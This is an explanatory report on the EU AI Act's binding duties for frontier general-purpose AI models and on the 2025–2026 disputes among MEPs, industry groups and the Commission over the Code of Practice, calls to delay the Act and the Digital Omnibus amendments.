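# Members of the European Parliament and industry groups on binding safety rules for frontier AI, 2025–2026

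## What does EU law require of frontier AI developers, and how did the dispute begin?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications, and are stricter for riskier uses. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models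 with systemic risk", and they are commonly called frontier models.

The Act makes those extra duties binding. The Code of Practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, is voluntary and describes in detail one way of meeting them. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had negotiated the Act argued in 2025 that the Code let developers do less than the law requires, while trade associations for technology companies argued that the Code demanded too much. Both complaints depend on how much the Act itself specifies.

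### Which models fall into the category

The category depends on the term "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65) of the Act, such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition therefore excludes dangers that older, weaker models pose just as much, and the required level of capability rises as models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind.

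The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach, meaning that very many people or businesses use them, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health or safety, on public security, on fundamental rights or on society in general. Since foreseeable effects count, the Commission need not wait until somebody is harmed. Help with making a biological weapon clearly fits this broad list, and large-scale discrimination arguably does too, which left room for a later dispute about the risks a developer has to look for. Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", so that a problem in the model can pass into the many products that other companies build on it.

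Under Article 51, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the legislators used the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A floating-point operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

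A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, with a formula that is standard in the field:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. The factor 6 is the approximate work per parameter and token: two operations to compute the model's prediction and four more to work out the correction. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

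6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold, which this model would reach after about 4.2 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, but under Recital 111 the computation used for synthetic training data and fine-tuning also counts. A developer whose first estimate is just below the threshold therefore has to add that computation to the total.

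A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. According to the Commission, this can happen before training is complete, since developers allocate computing resources in advance. The developer may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission rules out the argument that existing safeguards have already dealt with the risk. In its view, a model that needs safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards count towards the developer's duty to reduce them.

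The Commission can also designate a model that has not reached the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A fairly small model with a very large number of users could qualify on that basis. The developer of a designated model must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

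The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, which Article 51(3) requires it to do "when necessary". At the end of 2024, the European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only "a handful of companies" developed models above the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission's web page on the obligations describes the threshold as under review.

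### What the developer must then do

Article 55 adds four duties for the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously) and a record of the results
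- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Under the European Commission's reading, these duties begin with the large training run that gives a model its general abilities and last as long as the model is on the market. The Commission counts later changes by the same developer, such as fine-tuning, as part of the same model, so they do not restart the duties.

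Article 55 is short for a provision that imposes such weighty duties. It does not list risks, set a minimum number of tests or specify a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" need interpretation. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), describes the Act's obligations for models as high-level and says developers may meet them by different technical means.

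### What the Code is for

Article 55 allows a provider to prove compliance through a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) points out that the Code does not carry that presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the Code was the only ready-made route. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

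Article 56 makes the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, responsible for getting codes of practice written. The AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, must aim for codes that cover "at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". For frontier models, this includes the type and nature of the systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them. The measures must be proportionate to the risks and take into account their severity and probability. The AI Office may invite developers to help draft the codes and to sign them, but developers can decline.

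Each of the later complaints has some basis here. MEPs could argue from the words "at least" that a code omitting part of Article 55 falls short of its purpose. Industry could cite proportionality and argue that it is odd for a voluntary document to ask for things the Act does not contain. Legally, the Code cannot reduce or add to the Act's requirements, so developers have the same obligations under Article 55 whether or not they sign.

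Signing the code changes how a developer proves compliance, which matters a good deal in practice. The European Commission's announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), promised signatories "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with developers that prove compliance in other ways. Both sides therefore directed most of their pressure over wording at the voluntary code.

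The legislators also gave the Commission two ways to go beyond a purely voluntary code. It may approve a code by an implementing act (a Commission decision supervised by the member states), which gives the code "general validity within the Union". A committee of national experts can reject such an act by qualified majority, as Marcelin and Apraxine explain. The Commission could also lay down common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 and arrived on 10 July. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Only its Safety and Security chapter is specific to frontier models; the chapters on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose models.

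### Fines and original dates

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent infringement, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million, so the ceiling for a company with a turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing it access to a model for an evaluation. It must consider commitments under a code of practice when setting the amount, which gives providers another reason to sign. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The 7% figure in some news reports applies to the Act's ban on certain AI practices, as the table of penalties in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows.

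The Act's duties took effect in stages. High-risk AI systems, which have their own rules and their own dates, are those in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, or those that serve as safety parts of products. The original timetable was:

| Date | For general-purpose models | For high-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin | |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines | Duties begin for systems in sensitive areas |
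| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for systems in regulated products |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, later put back the dates for high-risk systems.

Developers of new models had to comply from August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) confused the two dates, reporting that companies had until August 2026 to comply.

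### The negotiation of 2023

The dispute over frontier models began before the Code. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by the risk of its use. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. It wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models, including a duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The text then went to trilogue, the negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording of an EU law.

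In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate the uses of AI and leave foundation models to self-regulation under codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Parliament's negotiators kept insisting on binding rules for the most powerful models.

In a joint statement on 23 November, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), DigitalEurope and the heads of 32 other digital-industry associations backed the governments' move to limit the rules on foundation models to transparency. They objected to a special category for the strongest models, arguing that the concept of a "very capable" or "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". They also warned that compliance would cost well over €300,000 for a firm of 50 employees that puts a single AI-enabled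 product on the market. That figure concerns products, so it is weak evidence about what a few very large model developers can afford.

The objection about measurement was the stronger one. Legislators answered it with the compute threshold, which any developer can calculate, but a count of training operations measures capability only indirectly. The state of the threshold by April 2026 partly supports the associations' "not future proof" objection, although the Commission can change the number without amending the Act.

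The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The deal included the binding duties Parliament had wanted. It also kept the codes that the three governments had wanted in place of such duties, but as a means of complying with them. Much of the disagreement between the two camps moved into the drafting of a code.

### The parties to the dispute

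The Commission proposed the Act and is the only body that enforces its rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office oversaw the drafting of the Code and assessed the final text with the AI Board. The Commission's guidelines explain how it intends to enforce the rules, but only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

Two rapporteurs, the MEPs who lead work on a law, negotiated the Act for Parliament: Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew Europe who left Parliament in 2024. The shadow rapporteurs, who followed the Act for the political groups, included Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party, Svenja Hahn of Renew Europe, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens. After the 2024 election, Parliament's internal market and civil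 liberties committees set up a joint working group to monitor how the Commission applies the Act. Benifei chairs it with Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe.

Two trade associations did much of the public arguing for industry. CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American body whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. DigitalEurope represents national associations from across Europe and large companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as industrial firms such as Siemens. This wider membership affects what it asks for, because a manufacturer that buys its AI from other companies has more at stake in the rules for high-risk systems than in Article 55. In its 2023 statement, the association named two sticking points in the negotiations: the treatment of foundation models and conflicts with existing sectoral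 laws, such as the one on medical devices.

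## Did the Code of Practice weaken what the legislators had agreed?

The Code went through three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The third, published on 11 March 2025, set off the public quarrel with the Act's negotiators. That draft divided the risks of frontier models into two lists and put risks to fundamental rights and democracy on the weaker one.

### The two lists in the third draft

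Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, required every developer of a frontier model that signed to assess four risks:

- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale
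- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee and control an autonomous model.

The other list was headed "for potential consideration". It included major accidents, discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. A developer had to address one of these risks only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. As written, this was a conditional duty, but the drafters also referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which sounds like a free choice.

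Developers also had to define measurable tiers for the four mandatory risks, including at least one tier at which they would treat the risk as unacceptable. For all other risks, the tiers were optional. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, points out that developers therefore had to set red lines for cyberattacks but not for discrimination. Outside assessors would not have closed this gap, because they only had to examine the risks that the developer had selected.

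The two tiers predate March. Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared all the drafts in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, and traced the tiers to the second draft of December 2024. That draft put fundamental rights under "additional risks for consideration". Signatories would have had to consider those risks when looking for further systemic risks, according to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The third draft loosened this requirement.

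The drafters' reason was that other laws dealt better with some of these risks. They named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT found gaps in each. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not require one from a company that develops a model but runs no such service. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover a model built into a product outside the high-risk categories.

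### The negotiators' letter

In late March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. Benifei, Voss, Hahn, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky were sitting MEPs, while Deirdre Clune of the European People's Party and Petar Vitanov of the Socialists and Democrats had left Parliament. The eighth was Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister who had represented the Council in the negotiations during Spain's presidency. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported "seven MEPs", counting the two former members and leaving out Artigas. Tudorache, Benifei's co-rapporteur, did not sign.

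The signatories complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said was never intended in the trilogue agreement. They began with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), quoting its list of protected interests, which includes fundamental rights.

They then distinguished between which models fall into the category and which risks their developers must assess. The Act classifies models by capability or reach, but the signatories said the developer of such a model must assess any systemic risk it may pose, including every kind on the list. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, under which a very large platform must assess a set range of risks once the Commission has designated it. In their view, the drafters had confused the two questions by using a test for models to filter out risks.

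The signatories' last argument was constitutional. Under the case law of the Court of Justice, the legislature must set the essential rules on a subject itself and may not delegate them. The signatories concluded that narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice was "dangerous, undemocratic", and they asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did so.

### How well the legal argument holds

The signatories' quotation from Article 3(65) omits the definition's first condition, that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This condition describes the risk, not the model, so it still applies after the two questions are separated. Reach does not replace it, because reach belongs to a separate condition about impact on the market. The drafters therefore had a basis in the text for their filter.

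The negotiators had a stronger argument in Recital 110, which they cite in a footnote. It lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to democratic values among the systemic risks that models could pose, though a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it. They also had a point about reach. The Commission may designate a model partly because very many people use it, and it would be odd to do so for that reason and then ignore the harm that comes from wide use.

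Some rights risks may still pass the capability test. CDT cites research which found that larger language models can understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers, so this kind of risk grows with model size. Neither side's simplest position therefore fits the Act well. Rights risks are not automatically systemic, but a developer cannot know that they fall outside the definition until it has examined them.

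The constitutional argument is the weakest part of the letter. It relies on the judgment in C-355/10, which concerned a binding Council decision, adopted under delegated powers, on patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Code is voluntary and cannot amend the Act. The preamble to the third draft also stated that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that gaps in the Code did not excuse developers from assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The case law would matter more if the Commission gave the Code general validity through an implementing act.

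In practice the signatories still had reason to worry. A developer that has fully complied with a code its regulator approved has little incentive to look for further risks, and the regulator would find it awkward to fine the developer for not looking.

The letter concerned rights and democracy, though it is sometimes cited as a protest against weak safety rules. Its examples are models that adopt extreme political positions, help foreign interference in elections, discriminate or spread illegal content. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which the third draft already required signatories to assess. The draft's mandatory list also covered some of the letter's concerns, since a model that manipulates voters on a large scale could count as harmful manipulation.

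### What industry wanted changed

Industry groups, by contrast, objected that the same draft was too demanding. Twelve digital associations called it "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, and found the reporting duties too cumbersome. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that some technology associations also objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments. The think tank interface, which supported such assessments, described them as arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process.

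The most detailed industry case comes from two papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economics ministry in Berlin on 10 February and 8 April 2025. Both are listed in the German parliament's lobby register, under Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft objected to giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models along with time, computing power and engineering support. It wrote that companies normally give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It also opposed a requirement to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on evaluations.

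Both provisions were gone by March. In the third draft, the drafters explained that access through an ordinary programming interface (API) would be enough and that counting engineering hours seemed inappropriate. They attributed the changes to feedback from stakeholders in general, so the timing does not prove that Microsoft caused them.

In April, Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) went further and asked for external assessment to be optional. Its legal argument was sound but limited. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not say who must do it, and Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. Microsoft added that few outsiders were qualified and that the science of evaluation was young. The third draft had already made some allowance for these problems. The requirement for external assessment would start only in November 2025, and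 a developer that could not find a qualified assessor could go ahead if it took the added uncertainty into account.

Microsoft also wanted harmful manipulation moved to the optional list. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. Its other requests included dropping reports on near misses and dropping an assessment due four weeks after a developer notifies the Commission of a model, when the model might still be in training.

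### Who had access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, published the report *Coded for privileged access* in April 2025. According to Torchio and Goodger, the group alleged that industry had privileged access through meetings with the Commission and dedicated workshops. Experts from the working groups separately complained that the process had become much less transparent from around the third draft.

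The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) publicly announced dedicated workshops for model developers and for member states' representatives. It said the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. Anyone in the plenary, the full body of stakeholders, could join working groups and comment in writing, and the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft. Developers still had a channel of their own. This can be defended because they would have to carry out the measures, but they also had the most to gain from weaker ones.

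The changes to the Code between March and July are better evidence of influence than access, which does not show influence on its own. Neither camp got everything it had asked for.

### What changed in the final Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, reduced the sixteen commitments for frontier models to ten, largely by merging them. On four disputed points the two texts compare as follows:

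| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights risks | On a list for "potential consideration" | Developers must consider them, but need not treat them as systemic |
| External evaluation | Outside risk assessment before release, with exceptions | Outside model evaluations before release, with similar exceptions |
| Publication | Framework, plus the model report or a summary, where necessary | Summaries of both, where necessary |
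| Framework and model report | For each of the four listed risks, at least one tier defined as unacceptable | For each of the four listed risks, at least one tier that the model has not reached |

The negotiators won much of what they wanted on rights. A signatory must now list possible risks of all five types in Article 3(65), drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. It must then analyse each risk, decide which are systemic and describe the process to the AI Office. The Code keeps the capability test as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk.

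The final text still makes some distinction between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it as one that no longer does. An appendix specifies the same four risks as in March, which developers must always assess. Developers must use measurable tiers for these four, but may choose different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit. They must therefore consider risks to rights at the first stage, but must fully assess them only if they find them to be systemic.

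Industry lost on external evaluation, as the final Code kept the duty and dropped the delay until November 2025. It exempts developers that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which among other things must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. A company's new flagship model will rarely meet that condition. After release, developers must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code did narrow the duty in one way, by requiring outsiders to test the model rather than assess the systemic risks more broadly, as the third draft had.

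The drafters weakened the Code most clearly on public transparency. Under the second draft, developers would have published their frameworks and model reports with redactions. The third draft limited publication to cases where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a change the drafters said would align the Code better with the Act. The final version kept that condition, reduced the published framework to a summary and exempted models that count as similarly safe. The developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary. The AI Office still receives the full documents, but researchers, journalists and the public see less.

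The framework is the developer's standing plan for managing systemic risk, and the model report applies it to a particular model. Both survived mostly intact. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to define when a risk is acceptable, to add a safety margin for uncertainty, and to proceed with development or release only if the model's risks are acceptable. Since developers set these criteria themselves, much depends on how critically the AI Office reads them. The Office gets the model report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith. Torchio and Goodger object that regulators may therefore learn of a dangerous capability too late, and want interim reports before release.

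The drafters also weakened protection for whistleblowers. Their March draft included a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the AI Office. The final Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, although the EU's whistleblower directive still applies.

The Code granted one of Microsoft's main requests from April by dropping the early assessment, though a yearly review of the framework serves part of the same purpose. The Code still requires developers to get external evaluations and address harmful manipulation. Its reporting rules still list near misses as an example of the patterns a developer should include.

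### Reactions and signatures

On 9 July, the day before the Code appeared, MEPs sent the Commission written questions about it. Benifei and McNamara later welcomed the published text, with reservations.

The trade associations were divided. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, praised the added flexibility and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". The German digital association Bitkom (2025) also found the text simpler and closer to the law, but called the testing duties vague and the paperwork excessive. CCIA Europe maintained that the Code placed a disproportionate burden on developers.

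Torchio and Goodger report that by September 2025 most Western developers of general-purpose models had nonetheless publicly supported the Code or announced that they would. Only one of the largest companies, Meta, had refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it made the same commitments on systemic risk as the full signatories but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

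## Did the call to delay the AI Act succeed?

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code of Practice appeared, the heads of several dozen European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, including frontier models.

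### The "Stop the Clock" letter

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, sent the letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners, including Virkkunen. The signatories complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" threatened Europe's AI companies and made it harder for all industries to use AI on the scale that global competition requires.

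Those calling for a two-year "clock-stop" said that companies needed time to implement the rules properly and that the Commission needed time to simplify them. Companies waiting for guidance on the existing rules can start work when it arrives, but companies waiting for simpler rules have good reason to put off preparing for the existing ones.

Press reports at the time counted from 44 to nearly 50 signatories. The published list now has 58 names, representing 52 companies, five trade associations and the initiative itself. In *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, Kroet included Siemens among the companies, but the list has only Siemens Energy, a separate company.

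Few of the signatories build general-purpose models. The main exceptions are Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, ElevenLabs, which develops speech models, and Mistral, the French developer of large language models. Only Mistral competes directly with the American companies that build the largest language models. The other signatories include Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. The high-risk rules mattered more than Article 55 to many others, including Philips, which makes medical equipment, Axa, which sells health insurance, and Personio, which sells human resources software.

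Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter, but the Commission also lists the company as a signatory to the Code. The two positions are compatible, since a company can ask for a later deadline while preparing for the current one. Still, Mistral's decision to sign the Code weakens the argument that European developers needed a two-year pause before they could work with the model rules.

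Poland had already raised the idea of a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Even earlier, on 19 May 2025, Meta's German subsidiary sent Germany's digital ministry a paper as part of a campaign for a pause in implementing the Act, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2026).

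### Was the guidance really missing?

For high-risk systems, the signatories had a good case. The Act sets requirements in areas such as data governance, human oversight and robustness. Companies were counting on technical standards to turn these into something an engineer can test, but the European standards bodies were late. With 13 months to go, a manufacturer could start work from the Act alone, but risked having to redo the work once the standards arrived.

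The case for delay was much weaker for general-purpose models. The signatories pointed out that the duties would begin in August 2025 and the Code was still unpublished. This was true on 3 July, but the Code appeared on 10 July. Developers had also been able to read the third draft since March, and the final version kept most of its structure.

Companies had only 23 days between the final Code and the start of their duties, which is very little time to set up a risk management process. But enforcement was a year away, or two years for models already on the market, a point Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also made to Kroet. Kroet reported that Google and other companies had asked for a grace period to comply with the Code. The Code's lateness could justify a few months of leniency, but not a two-year suspension of the duties in the Act.

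Civil society groups also disputed the argument about standards. EDRi published the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* on 9 July 2025. In it, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote that companies were "mainly responsible" for the delay they were now complaining about. Besides EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, the organisations included Amnesty International and the European consumer association BEUC.

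Companies have a large role in writing technical standards, so the accusation that they slowed the work down is plausible, but the signatories gave no evidence for it. They cited a report by Corporate Europe Observatory to support their complaint about industry's influence over the standards, not to show that companies had caused the delay. Their argument also treats industry as one body. A small firm that sells recruitment software and has never sent anyone to a standards committee would face the same missing standards as a company that had held up the work.

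The groups had a stronger case when they asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change to the law. They warned that even "targeted changes" could weaken protections, just as they believed an earlier simplification package had weakened the EU's rules on corporate sustainability.

### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected a general pause on 4 July, the day after the letter. Regnier ruled out a "stop the clock", a pause and a grace period, IAPP reported. He allowed some flexibility on the voluntary Code, for which the AI Board was considering an implementation date of the end of 2025.

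The refusal was not quite final. IAPP noted that another spokesperson had told the news site Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the digital simplification package due later that year. McNamara, the co-chair of Parliament's working group, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work".

### What the Commission proposed

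On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk duties until after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were ready. The duties would begin six months after that confirmation for systems in sensitive areas and twelve months after it for systems in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

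The proposal contained no such delay for model developers. In its explanation, the European Commission described their obligations as "already applicable" and listed the Code among the initiatives that had clarified the rules. It therefore accepted the July argument only where guidance was still missing.

Trade associations welcomed the delay but wanted more. The German AI Association (2026), whose representative Robert Kilian had signed the July letter, called the proposal "a necessary corrective". It objected to making the start date depend on a Commission decision, because companies could not plan for an unknown date. Bitkom asked for a fast-track procedure for the delay in its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The original high-risk duties would begin on 2 August 2026 unless the amending law was in force by then.

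Besides a delay, manufacturers wanted to change how the Act applied to their products. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for AI requirements to reach machinery and radio equipment through the safety laws for those products, as the Commission had proposed for medical devices. In the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which the machine tool association CECIMO published in March, industry groups cited an estimate that complying with regulation costs the EU economy around €500 billion a year. That estimate covers all regulation, so it can't be used to judge the cost of the AI Act.

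### Meta's request to pause the model rules

The two-page paper *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity* asks legislators to go further and include general-purpose models. It names no author, but the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister) lists it under *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026) as a submission from Facebook Germany GmbH, Meta's German subsidiary, to the digital ministry on 26 March 2026.

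Meta asked for a pause of "the full AI framework" until at least August 2028, with a single start date for the high-risk, transparency and model rules. The duties on models had already applied for almost eight months, so Meta was asking the EU to suspend existing obligations. The pause would also have removed the prospect of fines, which would otherwise have become possible in August 2026.

By this time the Code had been published, so its absence was no longer a reason for delay, and Meta had refused to sign it. Meta instead wanted time for a "competitiveness-driven review" of the rules, which it said should have accompanied the Commission's proposal. The July letter had also asked for time to simplify the rules, as its second reason for a delay.

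Parliament's text included an amendment requiring national authorities to consider how their enforcement affects competitiveness and innovation. Meta also asked to extend this requirement to the AI Office, which would have given frontier developers another argument against strict enforcement of Article 55.

### Parliament's position and the final deal

McNamara led the work in Parliament for the civil liberties committee, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from the European People's Party, led it for the internal market committee. On 26 March 2026, the day Meta sent its paper, Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. MEPs turned the Commission's two latest possible dates into fixed dates to provide "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create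 sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent.

Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April but reached a deal on 7 May (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The responsible committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted the law on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026).

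Support in Parliament had fallen by 146 votes since March. The names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) and the group totals in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* show where those votes went. Each cell gives the votes for, against and in abstention:

| Political group | Parliament's position, 26 March | Final law, 16 June |
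|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 167 / 0 / 0 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 101 / 2 / 3 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Patriots for Europe | 83 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 74 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
| Renew Europe | 57 / 0 / 12 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 38 / 7 / 3 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
| The Left | 9 / 25 / 3 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 25 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 22 |
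| Non-attached members | 15 / 11 / 0 | 9 / 14 / 5 |
| Total | 569 / 45 / 23 | 423 / 57 / 174 |

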